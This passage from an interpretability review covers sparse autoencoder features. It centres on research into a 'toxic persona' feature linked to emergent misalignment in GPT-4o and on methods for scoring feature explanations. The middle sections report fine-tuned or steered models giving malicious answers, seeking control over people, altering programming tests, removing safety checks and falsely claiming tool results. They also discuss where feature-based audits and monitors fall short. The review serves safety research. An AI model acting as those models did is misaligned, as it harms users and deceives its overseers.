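The boundaries between neighbouring features may come from the SAE rather than the model. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows that an SAE trained on points around a circle can slightly lower its loss by dividing the circle among more features. A larger SAE might therefore keep cutting a curve into smaller pieces. Gurnee and colleagues found that crosscoders of different sizes divided the character count into similar ranges, which suggests that this did not happen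 here. They did find some splitting among three features that covered roughly 20 to 45 characters, where one was more active on long lines and another was most active near the end of the line.

Other continuous concepts seem to divide less neatly among features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts such as years, temperatures and colours. Reconstructing a concept's curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions, and the features partly duplicated one another. Most of the SAEs had some features that were active for years with a particular final digit and others that indicated the decade. "Years ending in 7" might be an accurate label for one of the final-digit features, but it would not show that the model arranges the years along a curve.

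Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering one such feature can fail because it pushes the activations off the curve. By contrast, moving the activations from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly.

Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find related features without knowing the concept in advance. Comparing the features' directions worked poorly. It worked better to group features that were active together, or excluded each other, more than their individual frequencies and their links to other features would explain. This method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and an unexpected one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers still consider it unreliable because features that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

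## The "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o

Gurnee and colleagues looked for the features behind a skill, predicting line breaks. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did the same for a fault in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it a little further) only on code with hidden security flaws made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this puzzling effect emergent misalignment.

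Wang and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice listed robbing a bank first.

The researchers measured misalignment with 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They replaced refusals and garbled, off-topic or absurd answers with new samples, so the misalignment score is the share of usable answers that were misaligned.

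### From 2.1 million features to ten

The team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, 64 of which are active on each token. They trained it on the middle layer of the base model (GPT-4o before its training as a chat assistant) because they expected the relevant concepts to come from the original training text. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model before and after fine-tuning. Each feature had the same direction in both models, so the team could compare its activations directly.

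For each feature, they calculated

Δ = (average activation after fine-tuning) − (average activation before)

over the tokens of the evaluation conversations. They averaged Δ over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and ranked the features by the result. The feature they later named "toxic persona" came tenth, so they call it #10.

A large rise doesn't show that a feature causes misalignment, since fine-tuning also changes the style and format of a model's answers. The team therefore steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features that had risen most. Instead of fixing the feature's activation, they added the same amount of its direction **d** to the activations **x** at every token:

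**x**′ = **x** + sM**d**

where M is the typical size of the activations in that layer and s is the strength of steering. The first round used a strength of 0.4. For the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, the team then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects, and #10 had the strongest of all.

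A strength of 0.4 is probably high for a single feature. If an activation were the sum of 64 perpendicular contributions of equal size, each would be one eighth as long as the activation, so a strength of 0.4 would add about three times a normal contribution. This estimate is rough because real contributions vary in size, but the steering experiments still have the limits described for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

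This procedure depends on already having questions that reveal the misbehaviour. To test how much this matters, the team repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. Feature #10 ranked 58th, and three related features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. An auditor who read the examples for the top 100 features would have seen all four, but would still have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

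### Steering up and down

Steering the original model towards #10 produced misaligned answers, and stronger steering produced more of them. When asked for one wish, for example, the steered model answered that it would like unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction made them less misaligned. The paper gives the rates only in charts. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that steering away from #10 almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

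The comparison limits incoherence to 10% so that features can't score well just by breaking the model. Even so, OpenAI notes that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes produces answers that are incoherent or end abruptly. The models fine-tuned on wrong advice were mostly coherent without such a limit, so steering with one feature only partly reproduces the effect of fine-tuning.

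A further experiment suggests why fine-tuning would increase this feature's activation. Wang and colleagues steered the original model towards #10 and measured how well it predicted the answers in each training set. Its loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the feature more strongly therefore helps the model fit the wrong answers by itself. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as misaligned.

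### What the name claims

The team based the name on several kinds of evidence. In web text, the passages that activate the feature most strongly include wartime German airmen's jokes about their attacks, a mock history of Texas that praises forced labour, and a report on an award for sexist remarks. In chatbot conversations, the top passages are mostly offensive text and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. The tokens that best match the feature's direction include "killing", "executions" and "assault", but also "allot" and "freeing". When the model is steered with the feature, its answers read like those of a comically evil character.

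The label "toxic" fits most of this evidence. "Persona" is a stronger claim, because Wang and colleagues use it to mean that the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits. To support it, they collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and had another model identify those designed to make the chatbot play a rule-breaking character. The feature's highest activation was greater on a random one of these role-play prompts than on a random harmless prompt 96% of the time, and greater than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

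The second comparison is more useful, because both groups of prompts try to get around the model's rules. But the grader looked for a transgressive persona described in detail. Such prompts are probably longer, and a feature's maximum activation tends to be higher in longer prompts. The experiment also left out harmless characters, such as a cheerful pirate. If the feature were inactive on those, it might represent hostile speech, with or without a character behind it.

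Other evidence for personas comes from OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice or insecure code, its reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT". This supports the idea that misaligned models take on characters, but it doesn't show that #10 represents one.

OpenAI's post calls the same feature "misaligned persona", which describes its effect on the model more than the text that activates it. Neither name covers all the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour. Steering with #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, although the fine-tuned models also gave wrong answers. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

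Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm:

| Feature | Strongest examples | Link to behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| #89, sarcastic advice | Long passages of deliberately bad advice | Steering increases misalignment |
| #31, sarcasm and satire | Sarcastic reported speech | Steering can cause factual errors |
| #55, sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Has the strongest effect on absurd answers |
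| #249, understatement | Fiction that plays down serious events | Rises after training on subtly wrong advice |

The directions of the ten features are more similar to each other than random directions are, but not similar enough to represent the same thing. Feature #55 was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in those trained on subtly wrong advice. These models also gave more absurd answers. This match between the feature's activity and the absurd answers makes the labels more believable, although there was only one model per training set.

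Feature #573 is labeled "first person narrative", which has no obvious connection with harm, yet steering with it increases misalignment. The label may be incomplete, or strong steering may act through other directions. The same could be true of #10, but it is easier to overlook there because the label is more convincing.

### Separating misaligned models from normal ones

The increase in #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others across the training sets in the main comparison. Some of this was expected, because the team had ranked features by how much their activation rose in nine of the misaligned models. The low values in models trained on correct advice are more informative, since those models were not used in the ranking. The separation still holds only for models trained on similar data.

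The team then trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers. With 5% incorrect data, #10 was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature's activation therefore rises at a lower share of incorrect data than the misalignment score does. Each mixture produced a separate model, so this doesn't show that the feature rises earlier within a single training run. An alarm set to trigger at the activation seen with 5% incorrect data would also flag models that pass the behavioural test, and some developers might count those as false alarms.

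One result suggests that such an alarm can be useful. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on programming tests, for example by altering the tests. The model scored 0% on the 44 questions, but #10 was more active than in a comparison model trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more willing to remove safety checks and more likely to claim results from tools it did not have. Steering the original GPT-4o towards #10 made it more willing to remove safety checks but didn't increase its false claims about tools, so the feature seems to account for only some of these changes.

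Some models fine-tuned on answers written by people had moderate to high misalignment scores, but #10 was not very active in them. Their answers were also much less coherent, and misalignment nearly vanished when the team excluded the incoherent models. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that this is a different problem, but a monitoring system that relied on #10 would still miss these harmful answers.

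The feature's activation also fell when the team trained a misaligned model on correct answers. About 120 examples of secure code lowered the misalignment score of the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%. After the health advice, the activation of #10 remained above its original level. Either the model still had some misalignment that the questions didn't detect, or the feature can stay active without causing any.

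Such quick recoveries may depend on details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B model recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they matched the lengths. They also found that sudden changes in the added weights, which earlier work had linked to misalignment, did not consistently accompany it. They did not examine #10, but their result is a reason to match the style of good and bad data before treating any internal change as a sign of misalignment.

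OpenAI's researchers wrote that they planned to use their findings in model audits. But an audit may not need an SAE to notice such an obvious problem. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared an SAE-based method with a simpler one in which a language model describes how two models differ. Both methods identified the harmful advice in a misaligned Qwen model, but neither detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model assumed its user was a woman.

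### Tests the feature has not had

Wang and colleagues examined the feature's strongest examples, but did not report what share of all its activations involve toxic speech. Its specificity is therefore unknown, and the weaker activations could mean something else, as they did for CLIP's East Africa neuron. They also did not measure its sensitivity on an independent collection of text by or about malicious characters. With 2.1 million features, narrower ones could activate in place of #10 for some kinds of malicious character.

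The negative steering changed the activations at every token, whether or not the feature was active there, so it was not an ablation either. It therefore doesn't show how much of the misalignment depends on the feature's own contribution.

The team also did not report training a second SAE from a different random start. They used a TopK SAE, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that many features in SAEs of this type did not reliably reappear when the SAE was retrained. The toxic persona feature may well be among the stable ones because it affects behaviour so strongly, but that is a guess until someone retrains the SAE.

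### Similar directions in open models

Studies of open models are a partial substitute, because they find directions without an SAE. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a direction by taking the difference in average activations between misaligned and aligned answers, then ablated it in a Qwen2.5-32B model trained on bad medical advice. They also added a direction from one model to another model that shared only its original training.

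In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) found the attention heads that contributed most to a similar direction in three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B. They then replaced the outputs of the top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table shows the share of misaligned answers. For comparison, each study also intervened on random directions or heads.

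| Study | Intervention | Before | After | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Ablating the direction, medical | 21.4% | 9.8% | About 22% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Adding a direction from another model | 0.55% | 3.55% | 0.90% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Replacing five heads, medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Replacing five heads, finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
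| Haseeb and Tahir | Replacing five heads, extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random comparisons make it unlikely that these effects came from general damage to the models, and the interventions that produced the reductions did not reduce coherence. Three of the five heads were the same in all three of Haseeb and Tahir's models. However, their generation test used only nine questions, and they caution that the direction may partly capture the content or style of the answers.

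These results make it more plausible that GPT-4o contains a direction like #10, but they don't support a single direction for all misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt compared the directions they found after training on code, medical, financial and sports data. After they corrected for the uneven spread of the activations, the cosine similarity was 0.27 between the code and medical directions and at most 0.12 for the other pairs. Repeated training runs on the same code data gave similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so chance differences between runs explain little of the difference between datasets.

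They also found that suppressing the direction during training can increase misalignment. When they steered a smaller Qwen model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, its share of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering with random directions left the share at or below the normal level. They suggest that training compensated by strengthening the direction. A feature that can be safely suppressed in a finished model may therefore not be safe to suppress during training.

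### A challenge to the persona explanation

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) argues that misalignment depends more on the training data than the persona explanation suggests. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from a model trained on medical advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 with the direction from financial advice, but −0.04 with the one from insecure code. Ablating the medical model's own direction lowered its share of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the code direction raised it to 15.28%.

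This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o, where #10 rose after training on either code or advice. The discrepancy could come from the models or the methods. A difference between averages includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers, such as topic and format, while an SAE might isolate a part that code and advice share. Applying both methods to the same model would help determine which explanation is right.

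Li and colleagues also measured how far each test question lay from the average training question in the original model's activation space. The fine-tuned models tended to give more malicious answers to closer questions. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. They argue that distance should matter much less if fine-tuning had given the model a general evil character. When they instead told four original models to act evil, the average correlation was only −0.08.

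The four correlations behind that average ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning on insecure code, so the test doesn't distinguish an instructed persona from emergent misalignment in that model. The distance results are good evidence against a complete change of character that affects every answer equally. They are weaker evidence against #10, whose activation could rise most on questions that resemble the training data. Plotting its activation on each question against that distance would test this directly.

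## Scoring explanations across many features

Wang and colleagues picked the toxic persona feature out of 2.1 million, and Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic script feature partly because it was easy to test. Features selected this way are poor evidence about typical ones. To learn whether a typical feature has a clear interpretation, researchers need a random sample and a way to check each interpretation in minutes instead of months.

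### A blinded rating

Bricken and colleagues manually rated a sample of features and neurons from their one-layer model. They thought earlier work, including their own, had relied too much on the examples with the highest activations, so they divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals. Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored examples from these intervals without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The rubric gave points for a confident explanation, for activations and logit weights that fitted it, and for specificity.

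Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant he could not form any hypothesis, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

This is good evidence that the SAE's features are easier to interpret than the neurons, although it depends on one rater, who helped write the paper. It is weaker evidence about how well the explanations fit in absolute terms, because equal-width intervals overrepresent strong activations, which fitted the explanations better. The team also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features (11%) because they were active on less than one token in a million or not at all.

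In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with neurons without using explanations, by measuring how much a unit's distribution of activations differs from one concept to another. In Gemma-2-2B and DeepSeek-R1, SAE features separated the concepts better than the models' neurons did.

### Explanations as predictions

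Hand rating is too slow for an SAE with millions of features. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the work to GPT-4. In this line of research, an explanation is a written interpretation, usually a phrase or a sentence. GPT-4 first read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. It then received the explanation and passages without the activations, and had to simulate the neuron by predicting its activation on each token. The score is the correlation

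r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) ⁄ √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

where aₜ is the true activation on token t, sₜ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages.

OpenAI published explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only about 1,700 scored 0.8 or more. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, according to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*. The researchers also searched that layer for directions with high scores, and these averaged 0.718. This comparison favours the directions because the search adjusted each one to match its simulated activations. OpenAI cautions in its post that the explanations describe correlations, do not cover a neuron's effects on later layers, and could fail on unfamiliar text.

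Simulation is expensive because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, asked the scoring model yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the model reads an explanation and a passage, and judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones the explanation describes. A common way to summarise the answers is balanced accuracy:

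BA = ½ (share of positive examples accepted + share of negative examples rejected)

Random guessing gives a score of 50%. An explanation that names the right token but omits the necessary context can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, so the two scores are more informative together.

Where researchers have labels for a concept, they can measure overlap directly. If A is the set of inputs on which the feature is active and C is the set that contains the concept, then

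IoU = |A ∩ C| ⁄ |A ∪ C|

F1 = 2|A ∩ C| ⁄ (|A| + |C|)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap measure from *Network Dissection*. F1 is the score from the search for the French neuron, written here in terms of sets. The invented feature from the first section was active on 1,500 tokens, including 1,200 of the 2,000 that contained X. Its IoU is 1,200 out of 2,300, or 52%, and its F1 is 69%. IoU equals F1 ⁄ (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank explanations in the same order.

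Bricken and colleagues also automated their comparison of features and neurons. Anthropic's Claude wrote an explanation of each unit from its activations, then used the explanation to predict activations on other text, with examples from the whole activation range. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to judge whether a token was strongly promoted by the unit or chosen at random. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This result gives typical features the same kind of independent support that logit weights gave the Arabic feature.

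### How the choice of examples hides errors

Bills and colleagues scored explanations on a mix of random passages and the passages that activated a unit most. This top-and-random sampling saves money, since random passages alone would rarely activate the unit. But an explanation can get a perfect score while fitting only a small share of the unit's activations.

A hypothetical feature is active on one passage in 1,000. Its active passages fall into five equal groups, with activations of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. The passages in the strongest group are about volcanoes, and those in the other four are about cooking. A model that has seen only the strongest examples writes the explanation "volcanoes". A simulator using this explanation predicts 10 for every passage about volcanoes and 0 for all others. The feature has a 99.5% chance of being inactive on all of five random passages, so we assume it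 is.

| Score | Five strongest and five random passages | One passage from each group and five random passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Balanced accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| F1 | 100% | 33% |
| IoU | 100% | 20% |

The first sample cannot show that the explanation fits only a fifth of the feature's active passages. In the second sample, correlation falls less than F1 and IoU because correlation gives more weight to large activations.

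Sampling the whole activation range does not help when an explanation is too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Every active passage fits the explanation, however weak the activation. The mistake appears only if a random passage contains "2001". If a share n of all passages do, the chance that at least one of five random passages does is

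1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If n is 0.1%, this is about 0.5%, so an explanation that is wrong about half the strings it names would nearly always get a perfect score.

Explanations of real features can be too broad or too narrow. One feature responds to "stop" after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI, a research group that publishes scoring software, points out that "the word 'stop'" would be too broad an explanation, while "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow. The examples shown to the explaining model affect which error is more likely. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based on the strongest examples were often concise but missed the rest of the feature's activation range, while examples from every tenth of the range could lead to explanations that were too vague.

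### Testing GPT-4's explanations

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8, using two sets of sentences for each neuron. To find instances that the neuron missed, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, then put each one in a sentence. To find unrelated activations, they searched a large body of text for sentences that activated the neuron, then asked GPT-3.5 whether the words it activated on fitted the explanation.

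The neurons were active on an average of 64% of the instances that their explanations described (sensitivity), and 50% of the activations in the test fitted the explanation (specificity). Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the explanation as the predictor and the neuron's activity as the truth. For a feature, these terms are usually the other way round. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

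These explanations clearly contain information about the neurons, but an engineer could not rely on them. The test was strict in counting every activation above zero, since GPT-4's scores mostly reflect strong activations. The 50% figure also depends on how many sentences of each kind the researchers included, so it does not give the share of activations in ordinary text that would fit the explanations. Among the 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's score. The narrow range of scores, all between 0.8 and 1, probably weakened the correlation, but within that range a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

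The researchers then tested whether the explanations identified neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their activations with those from the same prompt about 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen by explanations about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons chosen because their activations matched the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that matched best accounted for 80% of the effect.

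The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way, so the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons to edit. This result does not refute any individual explanation, because other neurons may have carried the same information, as in the ablation experiments.

Some explanations were also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the published explanations include the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not cover all Italian food. The researchers left ambiguous sentences out of their tests.

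### Which scores notice a bad explanation

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined how explanations are scored. They start with six pictures, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that is active on the first three. The right explanation is "pet", but "animal" does just as well if raters only check whether the active pictures fit the explanation, and "dog" does just as well if they only check whether the neuron is active on every picture that fits. IoU gives 100% for "pet", 67% for "dog" and 50% for "animal".

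Two tests applied this idea to 18 scores, using neurons whose correct concept was known. The first test removed half the concept's labels at random to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The second doubled the number of labels by adding random inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. The table shows how often it fell by more than 0.001, averaged over several vision and language settings. To pass, a score had to fall more than 90% of the time in both tests, and also in a version with simulated neurons.

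| Score | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the strongest examples that fit | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, random sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

In the first row's method, which may be the most common, people check whether an explanation fits the feature's strongest examples. Adding labels to the explanation can never lower its score on this check.

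Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 1,000 inputs in a million that contain its concept, and a broader explanation also covers 1,000 inputs where the feature is inactive. IoU falls from 100% to 50% and F1 falls to 67%, but balanced accuracy falls only to 99.95%, because the 1,000 mistakes are a tiny share of the 999,000 inactive inputs. Detection and fuzzing have the same weakness when they use random inactive examples and report balanced accuracy.

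In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how reliably each score ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives a value near zero. Correlation on a random sample reached 0.88, and the top-and-random version 0.66. They present their two tests as a minimum requirement, so a score that passes both could still fail in other ways.

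### Features from random networks

An explanation can be accurate and still describe something the network never learned. Some features may reflect only regularities in the text, such as the same token always entering the network as the same list of numbers. Researchers check for this by training SAEs on networks with random weights.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer model and trained an SAE on the resulting activations. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "span" or "file". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX documents or computer code, and the team could not find sensible interpretations for them. The team concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone provides.

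In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) reported results that seem to conflict with this. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 random features from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap was larger for small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' experience with a one-layer model.

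Bricken and colleagues asked what the features responded to, while Heap and colleagues' scores measured how accurately an explanation predicted the activations. An explanation such as "the word 'span'" is easy to write and to use for predicting activations, so a network with many single-token features can score well without having learned anything.

Heap and colleagues' other measurements support this reading. For each feature, they calculated the entropy

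H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token k. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of about 2.1. In the trained networks, entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones it tended to be lower, and it did not rise in the same way. The researchers also gave a trained model a new random list of numbers each time a token occurred, so that its features could no longer depend on a token's identity. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance.

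The entropy figures use only the strongest examples, so they may underestimate how many tokens a feature responds to, but they still show that an average score needs to be reported with a measure of how complex the features are. This also applies when comparing SAEs trained on ordinary networks. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* (2026) counted single-token features among 3.5 million features from five models and found that they were concentrated in the first layer. In that layer, they were about 46 times as common in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs as in a set of TopK SAEs of comparable size for Llama. A difference that large could raise one set's average score without making its other features any easier to interpret.

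### Features that another run does not find

The retraining experiments showed that an accurate explanation may also describe a feature that another SAE would lack. How many features reappear depends partly on how researchers count them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures based on the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ between feature i in one SAE and feature j in the other. The first is the average of each feature's best match, maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ. The second is the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, which allows two features to have the same partner. The third is the stricter matching rule that Paulo and Belrose used to get their figure of 30%.

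Automatic explanations collected by Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that features that rarely reappear across runs mostly respond to uncommon surface forms, such as particular strings of characters. Such explanations can probably score well easily, as with Paulo and Belrose's court-citation feature. Paulo and Belrose saw features change between runs in three language models, and concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

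### Scoring without reading the explanation

A scoring model could also do well by exploiting the way researchers prepare the examples. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text. In the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 Small, most positive examples are 17 tokens long, with the feature's strongest activation in the middle. A rule can therefore answer yes whenever the middle token is marked, without using any other information. The table compares such rules with language models on the same examples.

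| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing | Accept if the middle token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing | Count the marked tokens | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Bills and colleagues' simulation | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and the simulation scores are correlations. Neuronpedia does not store which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software. If the marks on the negative examples were random instead, the first rule would score 0.880.

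The third rule works because the published data list each neuron's five strongest passages first. GPT-4 did not see this order, but the result exposes a general problem with pooling tokens from many passages. A simulator can score well by knowing which passages activate the neuron, without knowing which tokens do. Chen separates the two with the identity

r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b ηη̂

Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' averages. η² and η̂² are the shares of the true and simulated variance that lie between passages. A predictor that output a passage's true average for every token in it would score η. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, η averaged 0.288, well above GPT-4's score of 0.160.

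This doesn't prove that the language models used the shortcut. In the few fuzzing examples where the position of the marks suggested the wrong answer, the models rarely gave that answer. Chen also compared simulation scores on the stored examples with scores on natural passages cut at random positions, which removes the position cue. The two sets of scores ranked 49 features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. There is therefore better evidence that the problem affects the level of the scores than that it affects the ranking of the features.

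The natural passages also provide evidence that scoring can work. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. Of the 0.331, 0.285 came from predicting tokens within passages. Chen recommends publishing every result alongside the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation.

### Newer methods and their validation

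Several methods from 2026 address some of these problems. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws test examples from each quarter of a feature's nonzero activations, and takes them from different articles than those used to write the explanation. In EleutherAI's current software, Chen found that 10 of every 50 test examples had already been shown to the explaining model. The newer protocol also includes passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. These are more likely than random passages to reveal that an explanation is too broad. Two models from different companies write explanations and test each other's, which reduces the risk that a model simply recognises its own way of describing things.

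*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) changes how the answers are combined. For each feature, a judge sees four active and four inactive passages, and the score is

I = 2r⁺r⁻ ⁄ (r⁺ + r⁻)

where r⁺ is the share of active passages that the explanation matches and r⁻ is the share of inactive ones that it correctly excludes. An explanation so broad that it matches everything scores 0, while its balanced accuracy would be 50%. One that is only slightly too broad can still score 100%, because four inactive passages are unlikely to include the exceptions. With eight passages per feature, the method is better suited to its purpose of averaging over 1,000 features than to judging any one of them.

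*ScopeSAE* (2026) still has GPT-4o rate features from their strongest examples, and checks its ratings against those of human annotators. Agreement with people suggests that GPT-4o applies the rubric properly, but people who see only the strongest examples would miss the same weak activations.

Most of these scores cover only what activates a feature. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its input. Their intervention score for such features is the average of

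log p(z | i) − log p(z | g)

where z is the explanation, i is text the model writes while the researchers steer the feature, g is text it writes normally, and p is the probability that a scoring model gives to the explanation after reading each text. A very strong intervention could make the output trivially easy to describe, so they compare features only at the same strength, measured by how far steering shifts the model's predictions. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses an AI agent to interpret both a feature's inputs and its effects. It fixed the thresholds for success in advance and kept 50 features for validation, but the same model wrote and judged the explanations, and two of the researchers carried out the human evaluation.

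For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE features to concepts that people have labelled, then tests each match on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. Making the SAEs larger sometimes weakened the match between features and attributes, and SAEs of moderate size did best.

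*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested explanations on people who had no part in writing them. Five medical experts read explanations of 30 features from a system that searches medical texts, and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were missed activations. The researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The result is good evidence that people can use explanations with very high scores, but testing whether lower scores reliably identify explanations that people should not trust would require a sample from the whole range.
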